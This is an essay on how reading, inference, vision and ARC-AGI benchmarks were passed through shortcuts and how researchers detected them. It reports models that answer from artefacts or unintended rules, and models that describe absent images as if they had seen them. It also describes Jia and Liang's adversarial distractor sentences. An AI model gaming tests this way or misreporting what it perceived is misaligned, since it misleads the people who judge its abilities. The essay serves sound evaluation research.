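Neural networks need many examples to learn from, and before 2015 the reading tests written by hand were small. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) introduced a way to make more than a million questions automatically. CNN and the Daily Mail summarise their online articles in a few bullet points. The researchers removed one name from a bullet point and had a program fill the gap using the article. For instance, the program had to work out which producer "will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson".

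"Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend" identified one shortcut in advance. A program that had read enough Daily Mail headlines could complete "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" without reading the article. The researchers therefore replaced every name with a marker such as "ent193" and reshuffled the markers each time a program saw the item, so that it couldn't rely on what it remembered about particular names. They wrote that performance on the questions therefore "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

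The researchers' best network answered 63.8% of the CNN questions correctly, but some very simple methods also did well. Always choosing the name that occurred most often in the article scored 33.2%, and choosing the name whose surrounding words best matched the question scored 50.9%. The researchers gave no human score, so it was hard to judge how good 63.8% was.

A year later, *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016) introduced a program that weighed eight kinds of clue, such as how early a name appeared and whether the words beside it matched the words beside the gap. It scored 67.9%, better than all the original networks. The paper's neural network, a simplified version of an earlier one, scored 73.6%.

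They also read 100 of the questions themselves:

| What the question required | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Finding the same words in the article | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase in a single sentence | 41 |
| Using a partial clue, such as a few shared words | 19 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 |
| No clear answer, because the software had confused the names | 8 |
| No clear answer, because the question was ambiguous or too hard | 17 |

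Hermann and colleagues had thought that most of the questions required combining information from several sentences. Even allowing for the small sample, the true share is unlikely to be above about 7%. And if a quarter of the questions had no clear answer, a perfect reader would score little more than 75%, so the network's score of 73.6% left almost no room for improvement.

I would not call all of this a shortcut, because recognising a paraphrase is part of reading, and the network answered 95% of the paraphrase questions correctly, compared with 78% for the eight-clue program. But a near-perfect score showed only that a program could find the one relevant sentence, which is much less than the original claim.

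### SQuAD and its human score

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed paid online workers paragraphs from Wikipedia. They asked the workers to write up to five questions about each paragraph in their own words and highlight the answers in the text. This produced 107,785 questions on 536 articles. A program must answer each question by selecting a stretch of the paragraph.

SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one a person gave, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose a person answered "movement of the monsoon trough" and a program answers "monsoon trough". The program's answer scores zero on exact match. Its precision is 1 because all of its words are in the person's answer, and its recall is 0.5 because they make up two of the four words in that answer (without "the"). F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5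 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67.

To get a human score on SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three people's answers to each test question, then marked the second person's answer against the others. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, losing marks mostly over how many words to include. These scores depended heavily on the procedure. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) reports 82.304 and 91.221 for the revised version of the test, while *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test, used another method on SQuAD and reported a human F1 of 80.7.

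In January 2018, Alibaba announced that its system had scored 82.44 on exact match, and Microsoft's reached 82.650. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported the news. Alibaba's system outscored people by 0.136 points, a difference of about 14 answers on a test set of roughly 10,000 questions.

Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) answered no. The workers whose answers produced the human score were given about 24 seconds and six cents per answer. Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher, told Full Fact that the human evaluation was meant to assess "the quality of the dataset, not the humans' abilities". One of the test's creators had said that elementary school reading exercises were harder.

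### A distracting sentence

These objections concern the human score. A more serious problem had been public for six months. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had added one sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs, chosen to resemble the question without answering it. They produced the sentences in four steps:

1. Change the meaning of the question by replacing names and numbers with similar ones and some words with their opposites. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
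2. Take a fake answer of the right grammatical type from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Pay people to correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

Jia and Liang tried this on 16 published systems. The average F1 fell from 75.4 to about 47 when they used a random approved sentence, and to 36.4 when they used whichever sentence lowered each system's score most. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random sentence, and to 79.5 when the worst of up to five results counted. Jia and Liang attributed most of that larger drop to ordinary mistakes, since five attempts give people more chances to make one.

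Of the wrong answers given by the four systems studied most closely, 96.6% came from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people. The systems seem to have picked a phrase of the right type near words from the question. This usually works on an ordinary Wikipedia paragraph because only one sentence is likely to resemble the question.

Training on such sentences raised one system's F1 on the altered paragraphs from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang used different fake answers and moved the extra sentence to the start of the paragraph, the retrained system scored only 39.2, apparently because it had learned to ignore the last sentence.

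The 16 systems did not include the ones that made headlines in January, so these results do not prove that Alibaba's system also relied on matching words. But the search record already showed that systems with F1 scores near 80 had done so. The natural response to a still higher score was to run the distractor test again before announcing anything about reading.

SQuAD's makers revised the test in *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), adding more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but aren't, so that a program can no longer assume that the best-matching phrase is correct. A strong system that scored 86% F1 on the old version scored 66% on the new one.

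### Withholding part of the item

Jia and Liang tested systems, but researchers can also look for shortcuts in the questions by checking how well a program does without information it should need. Researchers call this a partial-input baseline.

A hypothetical test has 1,000 items, each with a passage, a question and four possible answers. One passage is about a village bakery, and the question is why it closed in March. The options are "illness", "a flood", "a family holiday" and "the oven broke and the owner could not afford a new one". A researcher removes every passage from the training and test items, trains a new program on what remains, and tests it.

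Nobody can know from the question alone why this bakery closed, so the program should do no better than guessing. A right answer on this item alone would show nothing, since one guess in four is right. Over 1,000 items, guessing gets 250 right on average, and luck seldom changes that by more than about 27. If the program gets 400, the questions or the options must contain clues to the answers. Perhaps the right answers tend to be longer because the author took more care over them. A program that had the answer key to 200 items and guessed on the other 800 would also average 400.

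Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) applied this check to sentence-pair inference in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. In that task, a program is given a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and must classify a second sentence, the hypothesis, as definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. Paid workers had written the hypotheses for SNLI, a widely used collection. A simple program given only the hypotheses labelled 67% of them correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

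The workers had fallen into habits. They often made a sentence false by using "nobody" or "no", or by saying that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Many premises described photographs of dogs, so "cat" was another sign of a false sentence. They made a sentence only possibly true by adding a reason or a purpose. The true sentences often contained "animal" or "outdoors", as did the example in the workers' instructions.

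Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, did the same for five reading tests, scrambling either the passage or the question. Some of their results were:

| Test | Whole item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test (missing prepositions) | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| bAbI, task 2 (artificial stories) | 100% | 17% | 86% |
| Who-did-What (names missing from news) | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
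| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

On the Children's Book Test, a program filled in missing prepositions slightly better without the preceding 20 sentences than with them. CNN and SQuAD were the best of the tests, and Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "an unusually carefully-designed" test. The SQuAD program did no better than random guessing when the passage was scrambled.

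Chen and colleagues had already shown that simple word matching could answer many of the questions in CNN, and Jia and Liang had shown that systems tested on SQuAD relied on it. No partial-input baseline could have detected this shortcut, because a program needs both the question and the passage to match their words.

Kaushik and Lipton suspected that such checks came late because a paper that introduces a test may be more likely to be accepted if it leaves out an experiment that makes the test look easy. If they are right, the lack of any mention of shortcuts in such a paper is weak evidence that its authors looked for them.

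### How a flawed test can pass the check

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, proved the point by building tests with obvious flaws that the check could not detect. They made three copies of each item in SNLI, one for each label, and replaced the premise in each copy with its label. An item might then consist of the word "Entailment" (the technical term for "definitely true") and the sentence "Animals are outdoors". A program that sees both parts can simply read off the answer, but one that sees only the hypothesis gets the same sentence with three different labels, so its accuracy can't exceed one in three.

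A premise-only program would expose that flaw immediately, so they also built a version that neither half gives away. They added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the pair of code words determined the label:

| Word in the premise | With B | With D | With F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | possible | false |
| C | false | true | possible |
| E | possible | false | true |

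Each row and each column contains every label once, so knowing one code word doesn't rule out any of the three labels. If the test consists of only these nine combinations, any program given only one half gets a third of them right. A program given both halves needs only the table to get all nine right.

This proves only that such a flaw is possible, since no real author hides code words in a test. To look for something similar in real data, Feng and colleagues gave a program the SNLI hypothesis and just the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose to 74.6%, from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone, which is equivalent to solving 15% of the items the hypothesis-only program had missed. In one of them, the noun is "camera" and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". The program had apparently learned that sentences about crying are false when the premise mentions a camera.

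Feng and colleagues treat this as an artefact because the extra noun looks useless to a person. I find that example less convincing than the code words. People usually smile at cameras, so "camera" is some evidence that a boy isn't crying, and a careful reader who had only that word might use it too. A little of the 4.5-point rise may therefore come from legitimate inference rather than accidental patterns.

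Their general conclusion doesn't depend on the example. Nobody can list every possible shortcut, so a report that a search found none is much more useful if it names the patterns the method could detect.

### A shortcut that nobody takes

The opposite mistake is to find a shortcut and assume that every successful system used it. A program that has the passage may not need the clues that a program trained without it has to rely on. As *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out, success on part of the input proves that a clue is there, but not that other systems rely on it.

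Gururangan and colleagues looked for signs that full systems use the artefacts. They divided the SNLI test into easy items, which their hypothesis-only program had got right, and hard items, which it had got wrong. The best of three full systems scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on the artefacts.

The gap fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, since the hard items may also be harder for a system that reads both sentences. A system that just copied the hypothesis-only program's answers would have scored zero on the hard items, because those are the ones that program got wrong. A score of 72.7% means the system had learned a good deal more than the artefacts.

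A better way to test whether a system uses a clue is to change the clue and see whether the answer changes. In the bakery item, the researcher could shorten the right answer to "a broken oven" and pad out a wrong one. If the system switches to the padded option, it was relying on length. Or the researcher could rewrite only the passage, so that a flood closed the bakery. The system's answer should then change unless it ignores the passage. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) recounts that Srikanth and Rudinger used altered items in 2022 to test whether systems trained on whole items ignore the premise. Other researchers test systems on items by new writers, who don't share the old writers' habits.

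Jia and Liang's added sentence also tested whether systems used the shortcut. It broke the usual link between matching words and right answers, and the systems still chose answers by matching words. So there was evidence that 2017 systems used the shortcut in SQuAD, whereas the first evidence for SNLI mainly showed that a shortcut was available.

### Current models without the document or the picture

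Researchers have repeated the check on both text tests and tests that include pictures. SQuAD still passes. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), four small open models answered only 2.4% to 5.8% of the original SQuAD questions without the passage. They scored 52% to 56% on the revised SQuAD, but this probably means little, because "unanswerable" is a permitted answer and often the right one.

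Larger models can answer more questions from memory, so researchers screen the questions for newer document tests. *RECON* (2026) had three models try 1,604 questions without the documents and flagged any that at least two answered correctly. The paper warns that this screening guarantees these models low scores on the remaining questions without the documents, so those scores aren't independent evidence. Using questions about recent news is another safeguard. In *OKBench* (2025), people guessed only 10% of the answers before reading the article.

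Picture tests look much worse. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six tests without the pictures or videos, and without mentioning that anything was missing. The models kept 70% to 80% of their normal scores on average. They often described the absent picture in detail and reasoned from the description. One of the tests, MMMU-Pro, was supposed to exclude questions that a text-only model could solve, but GPT-5.1 still answered 48% of its questions correctly without the pictures.

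Those percentages overstate the problem, because guessing alone earns marks. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 75% with the picture would keep two-thirds of its score by tossing a coin. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the chance score from both figures before dividing:

share kept = (score without picture − chance) / (score with picture − chance)

GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without the pictures and 65.5% with them on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question, so it kept 67% of its score without the pictures. Guessing alone would score about 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 23.9 / 45.5, or 52.5%, which is still high for a test of vision.

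In *VMMU* (2025), a test of Vietnamese exam questions, commercial models averaged 51.5% without the picture, where chance was 25.9%. They scored about 21 points more with the picture, so by the same formula they kept about 55% of their above-chance score without it. *VMMU* attributes the score without the picture mostly to ordinary exam technique, such as eliminating implausible options and using knowledge of the subject. A doctor could similarly use real medical knowledge to answer from a detailed case history, but this is a shortcut if the test is supposed to show that a model can read an X-ray.

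Compromised questions are also easy to overcount. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models answered 46% of 4,751 picture questions correctly without the picture. The figure was 61% for multiple-choice questions, but five independent guessers would have reached 70%. The 17.5% figure for open-ended questions, excluding yes-or-no ones, is more informative because a blind guess at those is seldom right.

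Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models and five answer options, lucky guesses alone would remove about half of the questions. They removed 77% of MicroVQA, a microscopy test, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter had removed the model's lucky guesses and kept the questions whose wording misled it, so the remaining score is weak evidence of how well it interprets images. Asadi and colleagues treat the filtered scores as useful only for comparing the models involved.

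Most of these experiments are also weaker searches than the ones from 2018, because nobody trained the models to exploit the questions. Asadi and colleagues did this with ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test. They trained a small text-only model on its questions, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that the test has a shortcut, but not that the leading models were using it. Their lower scores suggest that they weren't exploiting it fully.

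Even the wording of the instructions affects what a search finds. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when the researchers told it that the picture was missing and asked it to guess. Many authors screen their questions this way, so a test can pass the screening even if a model can answer some of its questions without the pictures.

In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49% to 60% without the picture and 57% to 94% with it. The authors then repeated part of their analysis on only the questions that each model had answered wrongly without the picture. Writing questions carefully can also keep scores low when the pictures are removed. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which asks for intuitive judgements about scenes, a model scored 53.6% with the pictures and 6.6% without them, and it passed only 4 of the 522 tasks on all three attempts without pictures. A shortcut that needed both the question and the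 picture would not have affected the 6.6% score, so this test could not have detected it.

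## What happened when a test was rebuilt after each shortcut was found?

SQuAD's makers revised their test once, after Jia and Liang showed how systems were passing it. The makers of the ARC puzzles have rebuilt theirs twice, using the results of earlier attempts to decide what to change. Chollet published the first version, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019. Its makers now call it ARC-AGI-1, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. By November 2026, the best systems scored above 95% on all three.

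### How a puzzle works

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this invented example, 0 is an empty cell and 3 is a green one:

| | Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
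| Top row | 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 3 3 0 |
| Middle row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Bottom row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 3 | 3 0 0 | 0 3 3 | 3 0 0 |

The rule is to mirror the grid from left to right and let the green cells fall to the bottom. The correct answer has an empty top row, 0 0 3 in the middle and 0 3 3 at the bottom. Real puzzles have up to 30 rows and columns, ten colours and typically three examples. The solver gets two attempts, and one wrong cell makes an answer wrong.

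Chollet tried to make built-in knowledge and large amounts of training data useless for the test. He kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles secret. Each puzzle had its own rule and only a few examples, so practice on one was not supposed to help much with the next. The puzzles required only basic ideas that young children have, such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, and no language or facts.

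### Brute-force program search

In 2020, 914 teams entered a contest on the puzzles at Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) explains that the two best programs relied on a list of grid operations written by hand. Each program tried many chains of these operations, looking for one that turned every example input into its output, and then applied that chain to the test input.

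Suppose such a program has four operations: mirror left to right, mirror top to bottom, rotate a quarter-turn clockwise, and let the cells fall. These make 20 chains of one or two steps. Eight of the chains, including two quarter-turns in a row, give the right output for the first example above. Only two of those eight also work for the second example. Both mirror left to right and let the cells fall, but in opposite orders. The order never changes the result, so the program can use either one. It needs no insight into the puzzle, because a programmer already put the right operations on the list.

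The number of chains grows quickly with their length. The program that came second in 2020 had 50 operations, which can form 2,500 two-step chains but more than 300 million five-step chains. It therefore used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the more promising chains instead of trying every chain.

The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Its author wrote, "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI". No entry based on neural networks scored above 1%.

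The best score made the test look more resistant to this shortcut than it was. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49% of the hidden puzzles were solved by at least one entry, mostly by some form of brute-force search. That figure shows how many puzzles the method could solve, although nobody could have scored 49% just by pooling the entries, because they would have had to pick the right answer to each puzzle from hundreds of candidates. One program of this kind later scored 40% by itself.

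### A prize and a premature conclusion

The best score rose only from 20% to 33% between 2020 and early 2024. Chollet and Mike Knoop then founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%. The 2024 contest attracted 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries, but the best score was 55.5%.

Most of the leading entries used test-time training, in which a program fine-tunes a language model on a single puzzle's examples, and on altered copies of them, before predicting the answer. Many teams had also trained their models in advance on artificial puzzles, and one public collection contained 400,000 of these. Chollet had designed the test so that nobody could prepare for it, but the artificial puzzles let teams practise on a huge scale.

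Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) nevertheless wrote in *ARC Prize 2024* that the test had survived five months of intense scrutiny with large prizes on offer, and that this was "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Their abstract described the situation as of 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced that o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, had scored 76% on a similar hidden set, and 88% when it used much more computing power.

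The contest's failed entries were evidence only about cheap methods, because each entry had to finish within 12 hours on a single graphics processor, or about $10 of computing for 100 puzzles. A separate leaderboard allowed entrants to spend up to $10,000, but its best score was about the same. Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that massive computing might not be necessary. They also estimated that an existing method could reach 85% by generating about 100 million programs per puzzle, which nobody had tried and which would cost millions of dollars.

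Estimates of o3's cost per puzzle vary widely. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) gives about $20 for the lower score and $3,460 for the higher score of 88%, while the ARC-AGI-2 paper gives about $200 and $20,000. Even by the smaller estimate, the 88% run cost more than 30,000 times as much per puzzle as the contest allowed. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

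### Did o3 succeed by trial and error?

Pfister and Jud argued in January 2025 that o3's score was not a sign of intelligence. Every ARC rule, they said, is a combination of a small number of basic operations, and a solver can check any candidate rule against the examples before it submits an answer. A system with enough computing power can therefore try huge numbers of combinations until one fits, and in their view o3 had done this. Most real problems don't allow this kind of trial and error; pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine, for instance, spoils the drink. Real problems also often require people to decide how to represent the situation, whereas ARC supplies the representation as a grid.

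They were right about the puzzles, as the 2020 contest had already shown. Their claim about o3 is less certain. They inferred that it relied on mass trial mainly from the cost and from Chollet's remark that o3 had to explore an enormous number of paths. But nobody had given o3 a list of grid operations, so it must have drawn on its training to come up with candidate rules, which the 2020 programs could not do.

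Later models passed the test much more cheaply, so trying out thousands of rules is a poor explanation for their scores too. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for $1.88 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote only 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning on one puzzle, too few to write out and check that many rules. Either these models had become good at finding rules, or they had practised on many similar puzzles.

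Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough", but added that the benchmark was not a conclusive test for AGI. He and his colleagues have since said that reasoning models have some ability to solve new problems, while arguing that practice also inflates their scores.

### A second version that was harder for everyone

The makers had begun work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021. They made several of their changes because brute-force search had solved almost half of the old hidden puzzles. The new puzzles had larger grids and several interacting rules. In some, each step depends on the result of the one before, so a search would have to find a very long chain of operations. The makers also compared the puzzles and removed any pair that a single program seemed likely to solve.

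Another problem was that contestants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles since 2020. Each score revealed a little about the answers, and a team could keep whatever changes to its program raised its score. The second version therefore has one hidden set of 120 puzzles for scores during a contest and another for the final result. The makers also tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people solved.

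By May 2025, the new version had brought every kind of system close to zero:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 contest (brute-force search) | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Winner of the 2024 contest (test-time training) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |

On the new puzzles, the 2020 program's score fell by a factor of about 11 and o3's by a factor of about 18. These ratios are rough, because Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% as mostly noise. If the makers had only removed puzzles open to brute-force search, the 2020 program should have lost far more of its score than o3. But the new puzzles were clearly harder for every method, so the lower scores do not show which systems had used a shortcut on the old ones.

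Scores soon rose. The winner of the 2025 contest reached 24% under tight limits on computing, after training on hundreds of thousands of artificial examples. Early in 2026, an independent researcher's solver reached 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes how the solver collected up to 29 candidate answers from leading language models, which worked with the grids as text, as pictures or through computer code. A judge model then compared the reasoning behind all the candidates in three separate runs, and the solver submitted the two highest-rated answers. The best single models in Land's comparison scored about 54%. The solver still used search, but over dozens of reasoned answers instead of millions of blind combinations. Within weeks, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% for about a third of the cost.

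The makers read Gemini 3's written reasoning and found a clue to how models were improving. Their prompt gave the grids as digits and did not mention ARC or any colours, but the model wrote "Target is Green (3)", and ARC does use 3 for green. So ARC puzzles must have been well represented in its training. Chollet and colleagues say that this probably helps models solve the puzzles, but that they can't measure how much or tell whether developers included the puzzles on purpose.

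*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, describes how such practice could work. A model invents new puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times would cover most of the kinds of rule the hidden puzzles are likely to use. Keeping the puzzles secret would then give little protection, because only their details would be new, as with the pictures of stars and moons.

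Passing ARC-AGI-2 was more informative in one respect, because the simple searches of 2020 could no longer produce a high score. But contestants had been training on artificial puzzles before it came out, and it kept the format that made this training useful. Pfister and Jud had warned two months before its release that small changes within the same format would not be enough. The new version mostly just delayed this second shortcut, by less than a year.

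### Right answers from unintended rules

A score doesn't show which rule a system used, but researchers can ask for the rule along with the answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same format, each about a basic concept such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They gave the grids as digits to three reasoning models from 2025 and compared the models' stated rules with the ones the puzzle designers had intended. They also had rules from people who had seen the puzzles as pictures.

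One puzzle shows a row of colours, coded as arbitrary digits, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the digits that appeared least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and happens to give the right answer, but the numerical order of the digits means nothing. Beger and colleagues classed such rules as unintended, and classed rules that did not fit the examples as wrong.

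| | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns divide the puzzles that each solver got right. More than a quarter of the right answers from o3 and Gemini were based on an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and about 7% of people's. If solvers got credit only for right answers with the intended rule, o3 would score about 55% and people would score between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of people's unclear rules were the intended ones. So o3's small lead over people would shrink to about a point at best, and might become a deficit of about 13 points.

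A stated rule doesn't prove how a model reached its answer, although Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the answer in over 90% of the cases they checked. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people might have used the order of the digits too if they had seen digits. Most of the models' right answers came with the intended rule, so shortcuts explain only a minority of them. When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, their scores instead understated how often they could state the intended rule. o3 stated it for 40.0% of the puzzles but solved only 29.2%, partly because it had trouble reading the grids.

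Beger and colleagues also replaced the digits in the public ARC puzzles with punctuation marks, which leaves the rules unchanged. In two runs, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% to 63% and from 81% to 67%. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to 17% in one run and 13% in the other. The scores most likely fell because the model was trained on puzzles that used the usual digits, though it may also handle digits better than punctuation for reasons unrelated to ARC. On ARC-AGI-1, it kept more than four-fifths of its score, so familiarity with the digits cannot account for most of its success there.

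### A third version without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The scoring penalises trial and error. On each level, the number of actions a fairly good human player needed is divided by the number the system took, and the result is squared to give the system's score, with a cap for very fast solutions. If the human needed 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. This largely addresses Pfister and Jud's criticism, because extra attempts now lower the score. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, so a model can still consider many plans, but first it has to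 learn how the game works by playing it.

Before the launch, the makers also looked for shortcuts in a way they had not for the earlier versions. They ran random players for up to a million steps to check that no level after the first could be won by luck. In the summer of 2025, they released three games and held a contest on three hidden ones. The winner scored 12.58% with a network that learned which actions changed the picture and then explored as many of those actions as it could.

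Other teams wrote harnesses, which are programs that give a language model extra memory, tools or strategies. Two of these harnesses solved all three public games. The benchmark's makers then took harnesses built around a few public games and tested them on games the harness writers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, and zero without it. On another game it scored zero either way, which showed that much of the skill had come from the people who wrote the harness.

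For this reason, the official leaderboard uses no harness and ignores the public games. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, and its makers designed the hidden games to be different in kind. For ARC-AGI-2, they had instead matched the public and hidden sets in difficulty so that results on one would predict results on the other. The change seems to have worked, at least for small teams. ARC Prize reports that one prize-winner in its 2026 contest found the public games an unreliable guide to the hidden score.

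At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize listed these results by late November:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |

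These five models score about the same on ARC-AGI-1 but fall into two groups on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small is within two points of the leaders on the oldest test but does poorly on the newest, so a high score on the grid puzzles is weak evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The high score might come from practice on the puzzle format. But the games also require exploration and long plans, so a model could solve the puzzles without shortcuts and still do poorly on the games.

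A pass on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of an ability to learn new tasks than a pass on either earlier version, because both of the main known shortcuts are harder to use. Practice on the public games doesn't cover the hidden ones, and trying large numbers of possibilities ruins the score. But the leading systems' scores rose from almost zero to almost perfect in about eight months, and outsiders can't see what the developers trained them on. *ARC-AGI-3* lists training on large numbers of artificial look-alike games as a way to inflate scores, and the foundation promises only to discount it as far as possible. Rebuilding the test also meant restarting the record of searches for shortcuts almost from scratch, since five years of failed searches on grid puzzles are little evidence about shortcuts in games.

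ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why the two models failed. The foundation's staff wrote down a winning strategy for every public game and had AI coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. The same comparison on hidden games that models have won could show whether those models had worked out the rules, which Beger and colleagues tried to find out for the puzzles.

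## Can the search for shortcuts be built into a test?

ARC-AGI-3's developers looked for shortcuts before they launched it. Most older tests went through much less of this searching, and people found their shortcuts only after programs had scored well. Test developers can now have software do much of the searching before release. They then know exactly which methods failed to find a shortcut, and they can measure how often those methods find one that exists.

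### Removing items that are too easy to predict

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, built a search of this kind into a much larger successor to the Winograd schemas. They suspected that people who write thousands of puzzles fall into habits that nobody can spot by reading the puzzles one at a time. They paid online workers 40 cents for each pair of twin sentences and collected about 77,000 sentences. Other workers rejected those that were ambiguous or solvable by simple word association, which left 53,000. A program called AFLite then filtered the collection in five steps:

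1. Fine-tune the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 of the sentences and discard them. Use the model to convert each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers that summarises it.
2. Train 64 very simple classifiers, each on a different random selection of 10,000 sentences. A classifier sees only the numbers and predicts whether the answer is the first noun or the second.
3. Have each classifier predict the answers to the sentences it did not train on, and record how often the predictions for each sentence are right.
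4. Remove the 500 most predictable sentences, but only those with at least 75% of predictions right.
5. Start again from step 2 with the remaining sentences, and stop when a round removes fewer than 500.

If 50 of the classifiers did not train on a sentence and 45 of them predict its answer correctly, the sentence scores 90% and the filter may remove it. The classifiers are too simple to reason about trophies and suitcases, so if most of them can predict an answer after training on different samples, the answer probably follows a pattern found throughout the collection. After about 70 rounds, 12,282 sentences remained, roughly a quarter of the 47,000.

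The filter removed one pair of sentences in which a monkey loves playing with some balls but ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. A program can work out what "them" refers to just by matching the pleasant word with the thing the monkey loves and the unpleasant word with the thing he ignores. No single word reveals the answer, so another filter, based on word counts, left most of this kind of pattern in place.

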